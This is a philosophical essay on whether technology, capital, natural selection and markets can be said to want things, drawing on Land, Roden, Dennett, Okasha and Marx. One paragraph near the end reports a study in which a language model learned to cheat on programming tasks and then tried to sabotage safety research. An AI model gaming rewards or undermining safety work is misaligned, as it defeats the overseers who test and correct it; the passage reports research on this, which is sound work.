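Kelly thinks feedback gives technology tendencies that people can still guide. The British philosopher Nick Land thinks feedback gives capital a purpose of its own, and he does not expect people to stay in charge. His *Machinic Desire* (1993) explicitly builds on *Anti-Oedipus*, where desire produces things and belongs to no subject. He calls this desire "efficient and not aspirational".

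Land contrasts positive feedback with Freud's picture of the nervous system as a device for getting rid of stimulation. In Freud's picture, hunger disturbs us and a meal restores the balance, much as a thermostat restores a room's temperature. Engineers call this negative feedback. In positive feedback, each result leads to more of the same, as when an addict's dose makes him need a larger one. Land treats a financier who is trying to double $10 billion as an example of positive feedback. He thinks "greed" is the wrong word for the financier's motive, because the financier is serving a process in which money makes more money, and his personal tastes have little to do with it.

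Nick Land adapts a theory about the origin of life from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith. Cairns-Smith suggested that clay crystals were the first things on Earth to copy themselves, and that they came to build the components of DNA, which eventually copied itself without them. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought a similar change might now be under way. In Land's version, human beings take the place of the clay, and capital is an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from what they provide. He calls the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future".

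Epoch Magazine explains that Land deliberately disrupts the assumption that causes come before their effects. A more sober reading is that expectations about the future shape what people build in the present. Investors pay now for what they expect a company to earn in ten years' time, and their money helps to build the company. In *Teleoplexy*, Land (2014) says something close to this when he writes that values which exist only as estimates acquire power over the economy. The chip industry's road map is an example. But the cause in such cases is a forecast that somebody makes today. Investors spend just as much on a forecast that turns out to be wrong, so the future it describes can't have caused the spending.

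*Teleoplexy* contains much less psychoanalysis and more economics. Land starts from the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who observed that production is often roundabout. A fisherman may go without fish for a few days while he makes a net, as a means to the end of catching more fish later. In an industrial economy, however, firms increasingly use machines to make better machines, and Land argues that the means of production gradually become its ends. He calls the resulting purpose "teleoplexy", which he says is indistinguishable from both intelligence and what biologists call teleonomy, the appearance of purpose in things that nobody designed.

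Positive feedback explains growth. An economy that adds 5 per cent to its productive capacity every year doubles that capacity about every 14 years. But a debt at 5 per cent compound interest doubles just as fast, and nobody thinks the debt has a purpose. Positive feedback alone does not even produce an optimising system in Flint's sense, since it amplifies disturbances, whereas a thermostat corrects them. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, a later text, Land writes that the circuit "grows in order to grow". Positive feedback explains why it grows, but to justify "in order to", Land would need something more, such as evidence that capital moves through new routes when somebody closes the old ones.

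Land's theory leads us to expect that prices will direct more and more capital into automation, self-replication and self-improvement, until the price system becomes a superhuman intelligence. He allows that research might disconfirm this, but he also gives several reasons why we might fail to see it happening. Companies and states may mask it, our legal ideas of ownership and personhood may lead us to misidentify it, and only the intelligence itself could fully understand it. Someone who looks for increasingly independent capital and doesn't find it therefore can't tell whether it is absent or hidden.

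Land also departs from Deleuze and Guattari, the philosophers he started with. They had asked whether the revolutionary path might be to "accelerate the process" of the market. According to an article in e-flux, they ultimately advised caution, while Land made capitalism the ultimate agent of history. This gives desire a single owner again, though *Anti-Oedipus* had denied that it has one. *The Ecstasy of Acceleration*, a study in Lithuanian, argues that contradictions in Land's work cast doubt on the break he sees between capital and human subjectivity. Dennett has no role in Land's argument in either essay.

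### Roden on growth without autonomy

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, asks what a piece of technology would need to count as an agent in its own right, and answers most fully in his book *Posthuman Life* (2014). *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden 2013) describes human beings and their technology as one planet-wide assemblage, the Wide Human. Mobile phones, toothbrushes and farm animals belong to it as much as we do. Part of the Wide Human would become posthuman if technical changes let that part go wild, meaning that it could keep working and reproduce outside the assemblage.

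Roden takes the word "assemblage" from the philosopher Manuel DeLanda, who adapted it from Deleuze and Guattari. For DeLanda, an assemblage has powers that its parts lack, but each part could leave and exist on its own. The second condition matters to Roden because it means technology could in principle separate from us.

Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, explains that something that leaves the network also needs some functional autonomy to be an agent. Functional autonomy is the capacity to exploit the world in order to survive while becoming useful to other things. A discarded phone has left the network, but it isn't an agent because it has no functional autonomy and does nothing to keep itself going. Functional autonomy comes in degrees, so a person loses some by developing arthritis and gains some by learning a new skill.

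Roden says that cities and financial markets depend on people to operate and maintain them, much as an animal depends on its vital organs. He noted in 2013 that the AI systems of the time also needed people to build and maintain them. One could reply that an animal is still an agent, so the technium could be one too, with people as its organs. Kelly does include people in the technium. But then the technium is not independent of us, and some of its apparent wants may be ours.

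Roden also distinguishes technique that augments itself from technique that is autonomous. The sociologist Jacques Ellul had attributed both properties to modern technology. Technique augments itself when each invention makes others possible. For example, engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into better computers. Nobody has to plan this growth, and perhaps nobody can control it. Autonomy would require the whole system to maintain itself, and Roden denies that planetary technology is "an autonomous monster" ruled by efficiency. He thinks it grows without serving any end. He can therefore accept most of what Kelly and Land say about feedback while rejecting what they infer from it.

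In these articles, Roden defines agency without using Dennett and takes his reading of Deleuze from DeLanda. Two of his arguments bear on Dennett's view, though Roden does not apply them to it himself. One concerns philosophers such as Robert Brandom, who explain agency by participation in shared social practices. Roden thinks they have to say that behaviour belongs to a practice wherever a competent interpreter would judge that it does. Their account of one subject then presupposes another, the interpreter. Dennett can reply, as Brandom perhaps cannot, that a real pattern exists whether or not anyone has found it.

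In his other argument, Roden imagines a "hyperplastic" agent that could change any detail of its own structure. If nobody can infer desires from physical states, such an agent could never work out what it would want after the next change, so the concept of desire would be useless to it, and we could not interpret it in terms of desires either. If such an agent were possible, the intentional stance would fail to pick out some agents. However, this single hypothetical case gives Dennett little reason to change his test. Roden concedes that a world like ours may not allow much hyperplasticity, and in 2013 he had argued that we have no grounds for thinking posthumans uninterpretable in principle.

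### The two lines of argument compared

None of these three writers defends his view by combining Dennett with Deleuze. Land and Roden build on Deleuzian ideas, but any argument that also draws on Dennett is a reconstruction. The table compares the positions on that basis.

| | What a want is | Is a mind needed? | What would show the attribution wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett | A pattern in behaviour that the intentional stance predicts reliably | No, beyond the pattern itself | The predictions fail, or a simpler description does as well |
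| Deleuze and Guattari | The making of connections between unlike parts | No, the subject comes later | They offer no test |
| Kelly | A long-term tendency that arises from feedback | No, a plant's leaning towards light is enough | The trend stops, unless he changes the measure |
| Land | A self-reinforcing circuit whose means have become its ends | No, the circuit is itself a kind of intelligence | Capital does not become more autonomous, though it might be hiding |
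| Roden | A purpose that people did not set, in a system that maintains itself | No, at least not a mind like ours | The system stops when people stop maintaining it, though by 2018 he denied that there is any general criterion |

Someone could use Deleuze and Guattari's questions about what connects with what to help decide what belongs to a system, and then use Dennett's test to judge whether it helps to treat that system as wanting something. The two approaches conflict, however, because Dennett needs a single system to predict, while desire in Deleuze and Guattari's sense has no owner or aim. Kelly and Land both side with Dennett on this point, whatever they took from other sources, because each names one thing that does the wanting.

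Dennett's method requires us to attribute beliefs as well as wants. Kelly gives the technium a long list of wants but never says what it believes, so we can't work out what it would do in a new situation. Land comes closer, because he treats prices as capital's estimate of what things are worth, and an estimate can be wrong. On his view, a housing bubble might be a false belief that led capital to build homes nobody would live in. This is more than a figure of speech only if it helps us predict something about the bubble that we couldn't predict from the beliefs of the people buying and selling the houses.

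## Whether selection gives a system wants

Kelly treats technology as a continuation of evolution, and Land compares the rise of capital with the origin of life. Living things seem to have purposes because natural selection has shaped them, so perhaps anything shaped by a similar process has wants too. But biologists and philosophers disagree about whether selection gives wants even to genes and organisms.

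In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Peter Godfrey-Smith warned biologists against agential thinking, which Veit defines as modelling an entity or process as making a choice to achieve a goal. Godfrey-Smith granted that this can help researchers find ideas, but he called it "something of a trap" because people who start thinking about little agents with agendas find it hard to stop. He used Richard Francis's term "Darwinian paranoia" for the habit of explaining every result of evolution by a plot or a strategy.

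### Dennett's demand for bad examples

Dennett reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews with replies by Godfrey-Smith. He thought it was the best book in the philosophy of biology he had read for a long time, but he disagreed with its warning against agential thinking. He had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" in which such thinking led biologists into fruitless searches or kept them from seeing a simpler truth, and he found none. Godfrey-Smith had also complained that agential talk mixes the literal with the metaphorical. Dennett considered this an advantage because he saw no sharp line between real agents and as-if ones.

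Godfrey-Smith answered that he accepted adaptation and objected only to picturing evolution as a contest between agents. He had argued that an agent has to last long enough to reach its goal or fail to. Organisms soon die, so anyone who looks for an agent behind a million years of evolution will probably settle on the gene, which survives as copies. Dawkins concluded that evolution needs such long-lived things. But a population can evolve as long as offspring tend to resemble their parents, even if nothing is copied exactly. Godfrey-Smith therefore thinks the requirement comes from the metaphor of agents, not from biology.

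Veit tried to supply the missing examples. One comes from experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, mutants soon appear that make a glue and stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Other mutants, which biologists call cheats, then live in the mat without making glue, and as they multiply, the mat falls apart. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also rescue the group, because they can swim away and start new mats, much as seeds start new plants. Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested this in 2014, starting with 140 beakers. Groups whose life cycle included the cheats did better than groups that got rid of them.

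Veit thinks that the word "cheat" made this possibility hard to see. He cites Corina Tarnita, who discusses a strain of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, that could form spores only by exploiting its neighbours. In the laboratory, it eventually evolved into a new type that did well on its own. Tarnita recommends the terms "producer" and "non-producer", which don't imply that one type is a problem to solve.

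These cases only partly meet Dennett's demand, because they show that biologists overlooked something but not that thinking about agents was the cause. Rainey and Kerr used "cheats" in the title of the paper that proposed the new idea. The word also seems to mislead through its moral tone. A biologist could drop that tone and still think in terms of agents, for instance by saying that the mat uses non-producers to spread. Veit admits that it is unclear whether the mistake was to treat the cells as agents at all or as the wrong kind of agent.

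An older case shows more clearly how thinking of something as an agent can mislead. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group won't run out of food. His critics pointed out that individuals who bred without restraint would leave more offspring and so replace the restrained ones. Thinking of the group as an agent with an interest in its own survival had made a doubtful mechanism look plausible. Dennett could reply that the critics corrected the mistake by asking who really benefits, which is also agential thinking.

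Veit has firmer evidence that such explanations seem better than they are. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and the viewers described what the shapes were trying to do. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano gets a similar reaction in his lectures with an orangutan puppet. If people see intentions even in a triangle, then a biologist may find it natural to say what a gene wants, but that isn't evidence that saying so explains anything.

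### Why selection itself makes a poor agent

The philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes two ways biologists may think in terms of agents. They may treat something that has evolved, such as a swallow or a gene, as an agent, or they may treat natural selection itself as one, as Dennett does when he writes about Mother Nature. Okasha often finds it useful to treat organisms as agents, but he would largely give up talk of Mother Nature.

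Okasha objects to talk of Mother Nature because he thinks it encourages the mistaken idea that selection is heading towards ever fitter organisms and perfect designs. He doesn't object merely because selection has no beliefs or desires, since biologists can describe an ant as an agent without them. Birch (2019), in a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, explains that selection does not reliably maximise any quantity except under restrictive assumptions. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that this way of talking probably does more harm than good. He adds that Darwin was uneasy about it too, although the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

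A simple model shows how selection can operate without a goal. A population contains three types of organism. A displaces B, B displaces C, and C displaces A, as in the game of rock, paper, scissors. Each individual meets one other at random and then reproduces. It leaves three offspring if it met the type it displaces, one if it met the type that displaces it, and two if it met its own type. If a, b and c are the shares of the three types in the population, their average numbers of offspring are:

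A: 2 + b − c

B: 2 + c − a

C: 2 + a − b

Say the population starts with 60 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 10 per cent C. A then averages 2.2 offspring, B 1.5 and C 2.3, so B becomes rarer. A soon does worse because it has fewer Bs to displace, and C takes over. Once C is common, B recovers.

| Generation | A | B | C | Average offspring in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 2 |
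| 3 | 70% | 12% | 18% | 2 |
| 12 | 8% | 12% | 80% | 2 |
| 23 | 7% | 90% | 3% | 2 |

By generation 23, A is about to take over again. In every generation, the types that leave more offspring spread, so selection never stops. Yet no goal explains the result, because a goal has to rank outcomes, and no ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The population isn't getting fitter either. Its average number of offspring is the sum of each type's average weighted by its share, which is 2 + a(b − c) + b(c − a) + c(a − b). The terms after the 2 cancel out, so the average is always 2, whatever the shares are.

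The swings in this model slowly grow, so in a real population one type would eventually die out. If A died out first, B would displace C; if B did, C would displace A; and if C did, A would displace B. With slightly different payoffs the swings would shrink instead, so the claim that selection wants bigger swings would hold only for some payoffs.

Such cycles also occur in nature. In 2002 Kerr and other biologists studied three strains of *E. coli*. The first makes a poison that kills the second, the second grows faster than the third, and the third resists the poison and grows faster than the first. All three survived on the surface of a plate, where cells meet only their neighbours, but only the resistant strain survived in a shaken flask.

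Selection does not always cycle. If each type always leaves the same number of offspring whatever the others do, the most fertile type takes over and average fertility rises as it spreads. Describing this kind of selection as having a goal works quite well. Dennett could also say that Mother Nature is short-sighted and wants whatever is leaving the most offspring at the moment. This description fits the cycle too, but we can work out what she will want next only by first calculating which type will leave the most offspring, so attributing the want to her adds no more to our predictions than saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

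### Genes that spread at their carrier's expense

Okasha accepts organisms as agents only if they have what he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its own fitness (Okasha 2022, *Goal Attributions in Biology*). The condition matters because wants belong to the whole organism, while functions can belong to its parts. A stag's antlers have a function, but it makes no sense to ask what they are trying to achieve. Only the whole stag can try to do something, and only if its parts don't work against each other.

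In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that kill sperm carrying the Y chromosome. These males have far fewer working sperm than others, but the genes can still spread. Suppose a normal male fathers 50 daughters, who get his X chromosome, and 50 sons, who get his Y. A male with the sperm-killing genes fathers only 70 offspring, all daughters. He has 30 fewer offspring, but his X chromosome leaves 70 copies instead of 50.

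We can predict how such a fly courts by supposing that he wants offspring, but the same supposition would mislead us about his sperm. Okasha gives a similar example from parasites. An ant infected with a liver fluke forages by day as if it wanted to survive, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps its jaws to the tip, as if it wanted to die. A sheep is more likely to eat the ant there, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle.

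Most organisms can suppress such conflicts, which Okasha thinks is why treating them as agents usually works. Wilson (2019), in his review of *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, doubts that the condition can do as much as Okasha wants. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, because mitochondria are inherited only through seeds. Okasha says that sterility can't be the plant's goal, though it can be the goal of those genes. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant tolerates the genes, or has decided to put up with them. We treat people as agents even though they have conflicting motives.

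Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees. But his alternative would let us say of any harmful trait that its owner had decided to put up with it, which would predict nothing. It seems better to attribute a want only to the extent that the traits work together. The fly can then want mates even if it wants nothing in making its sperm.

Birch discusses a subtler conflict, which the economist Arthur Robson first described. An organism has to choose between a gamble that gives it 1 or 9 offspring and one that gives it 1 or 8, with equal odds in each. If it wanted as many offspring as possible, it would choose the first. But suppose the first gamble depends on the weather, so all the organisms that take it do well or badly in the same years. With the second, each organism has its own luck, so about half do well in every generation, and the average is 4.5 offspring.

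Over ten years, five good and five bad, a line that chooses 1 or 9 multiplies by 9⁵, or 59,049. A line that chooses 1 or 8 averages 4.5 each year, so it multiplies by 4.5¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. Selection therefore favours organisms that take the gamble with the lower prize, because a bad year that hits everyone at once does so much damage. Birch sees a conflict of interest between a gene, which does best if it avoids shared risks, and the individuals that carry it. Even in a well-adapted organism with no parasites, selection can favour behaviour other than what we would predict by supposing that the organism wants as many offspring as possible.

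Birch also thinks that we describe organisms and genes as agents for different reasons. A flexible animal really does face options, in something like the way we do, while a gene does not. When biologists imagine a gene choosing which variant to adopt, they replace a complicated change in frequencies with a choice that is easier to picture. Birch finds this useful, but he calls it "more richly fictional" than treating an organism as an agent.

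### Agency as a tool of discovery

The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner thinks biologists need the concept of an agent only as a useful fiction. Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, argues that all models include features that the world lacks. For instance, the equations biologists use for rabbit populations allow fractions of a rabbit. He thinks philosophers who ask whether organisms really are agents should instead ask whether the concept leads to predictions that biologists can test.

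Gardner's main argument is that biologists often predict a trait by working out what its best value would be, and "best" makes sense only if they have some agent and some goal in mind. They don't have to believe that any real trait has reached its optimum. He adds that people can easily solve logical problems when they are about agents with goals, but fail to solve the same problems in abstract form, so a biologist who is free to think about agents will notice more.

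W. D. Hamilton's 1967 work on sex ratios is a good illustration. In some small wasps, the young hatch inside a host and mate with one another before the daughters fly off. A mother who wanted as many grandchildren as possible, and who had the host to herself, would produce only enough sons to mate with her daughters, because any more would just compete with their brothers. If other females had laid eggs there too, extra sons could mate with those females' daughters. When n mothers share a host, Hamilton's formula for the best share of sons is:

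share of sons = (n − 1) / 2n

This gives as few sons as possible when there is one mother, 25 per cent sons when there are two, 40 per cent when there are five, and nearly half when there are many. Biologists later found that female parasitic wasps produce a higher proportion of sons when they share a host.

Hamilton could have reached the same formula by tracking gene frequencies, and Gardner accepts that biologists can in principle do without agents, but he claims they would then make fewer discoveries. This is plausible, though Veit points out that biologists' fondness for the method doesn't prove it. Gardner also appeals to a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher, which he says identifies the organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. Okasha replies that Gardner reads his own agenda into Fisher.

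Even if Gardner is right about discovery, his argument supports only as-if wants. The formula works because wasps that produced the right share of sons left more descendants, whether or not they wanted to.

### Fodor on what a trait was selected for

The discussion so far assumes that biologists can say what a trait was selected for. Fodor came to deny this, and in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish between traits that always occur together.

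On Fodor's view, Dennett couldn't say that selection favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping, because the animals whose hearts pump are the same animals whose hearts thump, so both traits go with the same number of offspring. A breeder could select for one trait and not the other because she could have one of them in mind, but natural selection has no mind. Fodor allowed that a law of nature could also determine which trait was selected for, if by that law one trait always did better than the other. But he thought there were no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. He concluded that there is no fact about which of two linked traits was selected for.

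The philosopher Elliott Sober had already described a toy that suggests an answer. Balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves in a tube, and only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small. A small ball painted red would still fall through. Selection for size requires neither a mind nor a law about toys here, because a ball's size affects whether it passes through the holes and its colour doesn't.

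Biologists can do much the same with animals. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tails about half a metre long. Females might prefer the long tails themselves, or healthy males or good territories, which could go with long tails. In 1982 Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued the pieces on to others. As a check, he also cut some tails and glued them back at their original length. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most new females. Neither their health nor their territories had changed, so tail length must have made the difference.

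Fodor could object that an experimenter has a mind and has shown only what happens when she interferes. But a small red ball would fall through the sieve even if nobody had painted it on purpose. His argument is stronger where two traits have always occurred together in a species' history and no experiment could separate them. Dennett accepts that there may then be no answer to which trait was selected for, as with the frog that swallows a pellet. In most cases, though, "selected for" describes an ordinary causal fact.

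### From "selected for" to "wants"

A trait selected for some effect has a function and, in Dennett's term, a free-floating rationale, but an animal with the trait may not want that effect.

Okasha discusses small freshwater animals that move up and down in a lake during the day. Experimenters can use lamps to show that the animals move to keep the brightness around them roughly constant. The philosopher Larry Wright thought the function of this was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks it is more likely to be avoiding predators, which hunt better in bright water. An animal that wanted to escape predators, and could tell that its tank had none, would have no reason to swim down when a lamp was shone on it. These animals swim down anyway, so if they want anything, it is a certain level of light.

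Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. A biologist may explain this by saying that the workers want the colony to rear the queen's offspring instead. Okasha accepts this as a metaphor for the behaviour's function but rejects it as an account of what happens inside the bee. He writes that the bee "does not really want anything" and is obeying its hormones.

People do want things, so they are a better test of whether an animal's wants match what selection favoured. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that we should think of organisms as executing adaptations, not as maximising fitness. Our ancestors did better if they liked sweet food, because ripe fruit and honey contain a lot of energy. We inherited that liking, and following it in a shop full of biscuits can damage our health. Many people even buy artificially sweetened drinks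 with almost no calories, which would be pointless if they wanted the energy that led selection to favour a taste for sugar.

If people wanted above all to leave descendants, men would compete to donate sperm and few couples would use contraception. Most of us want sex, children, comfort and the good opinion of others, in varying degrees. Selection helps to explain these wants by how they helped our ancestors leave descendants, but many of us don't want to leave descendants at all.

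Gardner could reply that "organisms want fitness" was meant only to predict traits in the conditions where they evolved. Within those limits it often works. It can fail when used to predict what an organism will do in new conditions, because the organism will keep doing whatever its inherited mechanisms lead it to do. Okasha gives the example of *Portia* spiders, which take long detours to reach their prey and seem to plan the route. Experiments showed that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view. The rule leads it to the prey in most natural settings, so we have to test it in unusual settings to find out that it isn't planning.

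The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a more direct way to find out what an animal is pursuing. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes that food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the action is only a habit, but if it stops, it was pressing to get the food. Dickinson also required that the rat notice when pressing no longer produces the food, a requirement Okasha considers too strict. Either way, the experimenter learns what the rat wants by changing its situation and watching what it does, without knowing why its ancestors evolved the ability to learn.

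Under Dennett's test, a system doesn't even need a history of selection to have wants. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance producing an exact copy of him. The copy would have no history of selection, but the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as it predicted Davidson's. Davidson denied that the copy would have thoughts, because it had never learned what its words referred to. Those who agree with him make history a condition of having any wants, but they still have to explain which wants a given history produces.

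AI researchers have had a parallel dispute about reward, the score that a training program uses to strengthen some of a system's tendencies and weaken others. Some expected a system trained this way to want reward. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward shapes what a system does without necessarily becoming what it seeks, much as reproductive success shaped our taste for sugar. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) gives his view some support. In this experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage safety research, although nobody had rewarded it for that. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat,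 but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. Cheating earned reward in both cases, so reward alone can't explain the other misbehaviour.

### A product feature that survived its trials

Companies also keep the product features that perform best and drop the others. Suppose a company puts a red dot on its news app's icon for half its users. Those users open the app more often than the rest, so the company keeps the dot. Over the next two years it tries thirty alternatives, including a blue dot and a number, and none does better.

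The dot survived these trials because people open the app more often when they see it, so it has a function even if nobody at the company knows why it works. Fodor's problem hardly arises, because the testers can change the colour and nothing else. The company may therefore know more about what the dot was selected for than biologists know about the traits of many animals.

But the dot doesn't pursue anything. If users learn to ignore red dots and open the app less often, the dot stays red, whereas a thermostat would respond to an equivalent change within minutes. Birch makes a similar point about a watch. Its parts all serve one purpose, so it meets the condition of unity as well as any animal does, yet nobody finds it useful to treat it as an agent because it never has to choose between options. The app as a whole is like the watch if all its features are fixed between trials.

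The app, its users and the testers could be considered together as a larger system, which does recover. When users start to ignore the dot, the testers notice and try something else. But the testers want people to open the app and are paid to make that happen. Their efforts give us no reason to attribute a want to the app, just as the efforts of Flint's building crew give us no reason to attribute one to the bricks.

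Trials may not even have a consistent winner. If the company asks readers which of two versions they prefer, the results can form a cycle, as with the three types of organism. Suppose one reader ranks red first, then blue, then the number. A second ranks blue first, then the number, then red, and a third ranks the number first, then red, then blue. Red beats blue, blue beats the number, and the number beats red, each by two votes to one. If the company tests two versions and then tests the winner against the third, the survivor depends on the order of the trials. The number survives if the company starts with red and blue, but red survives if it starts with blue and the number. This can't happen if the company gives each version a fixed score, such as the share of users who open the app.

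Finally, the company could hand the trials over to a program that keeps inventing new symbols, measures how often people open the app, and drops whatever does worse. When users tire of red dots, the program finds something else without anyone's help. We could predict much of what it does by supposing that it wants people to open the app. We have more reason to attribute this want to the program than to attribute any want to natural selection, because the program's designers gave it a fixed measure for ranking results. But the want would belong to the program, and the symbol on the icon would be no more of an agent than before.

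## Whether market circulation gives goods, technologies or capital wants

When a company tests an icon on its users, a person or program decides which version to keep. In an open market, nobody runs the trials. Thousands of makers each decide what to produce next, and the resulting goods can look as if somebody had designed them to spread.

### How copying what sells shapes a product

Suppose that 1 per cent of the mugs on sale in a region have wide handles and the rest have narrow ones. Wide-handled mugs sell 20 per cent faster, and none of the potters knows why. Each month they make more of whatever sold well the month before, so the ratio of wide handles to narrow ones grows by 20 per cent a month. Wide handles make up 8 per cent of all mugs after one year, 45 per cent after two and 88 per cent after three. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that competition can favour profitable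 practices in this way, even when firms are copying one another or trying things at random.

A designer could have chosen the wide handle after noticing that people burn their knuckles on the narrow one. She would have known the reason for it, whereas in the potters' case the reason was a free-floating rationale. Most industries combine design with market selection. Engineers design several variants, and sales then determine which ones other firms copy.

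Either way, people's aims explain the result. Buyers want to drink hot tea without burning themselves, and potters want to earn a living. Nobody wanted wide handles to reach 88 per cent of the market, but each step in that direction served somebody's purpose. If people switched to iced tea and came to prefer narrow handles, the potters would drop the wide ones by the same method, and nothing about the mugs would counteract the change.

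Heavy cars are a harder case, because they can spread without leaving their buyers better off. A heavier car protects the people in it when it hits a lighter one, so each buyer has a reason to choose a heavy car. Once everyone has done so, the advantage disappears. We can still explain each purchase by what the buyer wanted, given what other people were driving, without saying that the cars spread for their own sake.

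Buyers' wants also come partly from the market. Geoff Pfeifer, in *The Question of Capitalist Desire*, reads Karl Marx together with Deleuze and Guattari and argues that Apple produces the desire for its phones along with the phones. He says the desire is in a way worth more than the phone, since another company may capture it. If he is right, we can't treat buyers' wants as the fixed starting point of the explanation. We would have to add what Apple wants and how it advertises, but we still wouldn't need anything the phone wants.

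### Commodity fetishism

In *Capital Volume One*, Karl Marx offers a theory of why goods seem to have powers of their own. In one of his examples, 20 yards of linen exchange for two ounces of gold, or £2. Suppose the price halves because other weavers have bought power looms. A woman with a hand loom now has to weave twice as much to earn the same money. She never meets those weavers and sees only that linen fetches less. Marx writes that what such producers do to one another looks to them like something their goods do, and that the goods "rule the producers instead of being ruled by them". He calls this fetishism, by analogy with religions in which people treat the products of their own minds as living beings.

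Marx thought fetishism came from organising work so that people produce separately and come into contact only when they exchange their goods. A medieval serf wasn't subject to it, because he knew that the days he spent on his lord's land were his own labour and who was making him do it. A peasant family that spins, weaves and grows corn for itself doesn't think of its work as a relation between linen and corn either.

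Marx did not think the weaver was deluded, since people in a market do deal with one another through their goods, and a low price does limit what she can do. She would be mistaken only if she thought that linen had this power by nature, as it has weight. Marx remarks that no chemist has ever found exchange value in a pearl. This argument does not depend on his theory that the value of goods is set by the labour time needed to make them, which most economists now reject. On their theories too, the price of linen depends on what other people do.

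### Technology as the subject of a verb

Leo Marx, a cultural historian at MIT, makes a related criticism in *Technology* (2010). He calls technology a "hazardous concept" because it lets us treat many human activities as one thing that acts. Until the late nineteenth century, the English word normally meant a branch of learning about the practical arts. Its modern sense caught on among American academics after about 1900 and among the wider public only in the 1930s.

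By then people needed a name for systems that included much more than machines. Besides locomotives, a railway needed track, stations, a company with a lot of capital, telegraphers, brakemen, a standard gauge and standard time zones. The boundaries of such a system are hard to draw. Car technology might include the assembly lines, dealers, road builders and glass industry, and at one time it provided perhaps a sixth of American jobs. Yet people who speak of "a technology" usually mean the hardware. Leo Marx thinks this draws attention away from the owners, managers and officials who decide how to use it.

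The danger grows, he argues, when "technology" or a machine becomes the subject of an active verb. His example is the stock sentence that the cotton-picking machine transformed southern agriculture and set off the migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The dates support his suspicion, since the Great Migration began in the 1910s and manufacturers did not sell mechanical pickers in large numbers until the 1940s. By then, many workers had left because of racial violence, low pay and the prospect of factory jobs. In the 1930s the federal government had also paid landowners to plant less cotton, and many of them evicted tenants.

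Leo Marx goes further when he writes that "technology, as such, makes nothing happen". Shortly before Kelly's *What Technology Wants* appeared, a post in The New Atlantis recommended the passage to Kelly. The writer Nicholas Carr objected in the comments that Leo Marx had gone too far in the other direction. Carr seems right about particular machines. The picker did cut the number of workers a planter needed, just as a frost can ruin a harvest, and saying so doesn't imply that either had a plan. Leo Marx's objection is stronger against "technology" in general, because the word covers nearly everything people make or do, so naming it as a cause hardly identifies one.

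A 2015 article in The Hedgehog Review defends Kelly's verb, arguing that speaking of what technologies want acknowledges how much non-human things mean to us and is not a category mistake. It also questions whether wanting has to involve the will, since we speak of instincts, of pets and of plants that want water. The second point is fair, but the first turns a claim about technology into one about people. A grandmother's ring can mean a great deal to someone without tending to do anything.

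### Consequences without agency

In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency*, the anthropologist Alf Hornborg (2017) argues that researchers should distinguish subjects from objects, and sentient things from those that feel nothing. He opposes actor-network theory, an approach associated with the French sociologist Bruno Latour that treats people and things alike as actors. *Agency ‘in itself’*, an article on archaeology, describes the broadest form of this idea, in which everything and everybody is a potential actor. In 1998, the anthropologist Alfred Gell sought a compromise and ended up assigning "primary agency" to living things and "secondary agency" to objects.

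Latour's best-known example is the speed bump, which slows cars as a police officer would, even when no officer is there. Hornborg can agree and call the slowing a consequence. The two descriptions differ when we ask who is responsible. The council had the bump built and can have it removed. Listing the bump, the council and the drivers as fellow actors can obscure the council's responsibility, though it doesn't have to.

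Hornborg's reasons are largely political. In *Submitting to Objects*, he extends Marx's account of fetishism from commodities to machines. He argues that a machine seems productive in itself but depends on unequal exchange between parts of the world. A Lancashire cotton mill, for instance, could run only while its owner sold the cloth for more than he paid for raw cotton, coal and labour. Someone who credits the looms with the output overlooks the enslaved people in America who grew most of that cotton for much of the nineteenth century.

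His opponents have political reasons too. According to the summary of Hornborg's chapter *Subjects versus Objects* (2019), they believe that the Enlightenment view of nature was linked to Europe's colonial ambitions, and they see themselves as siding with indigenous peoples, women and non-humans. They find the word "fetishism" condescending because it implies that people who see agency in objects are confused. But a distinction's history and political effects don't determine whether it is true.

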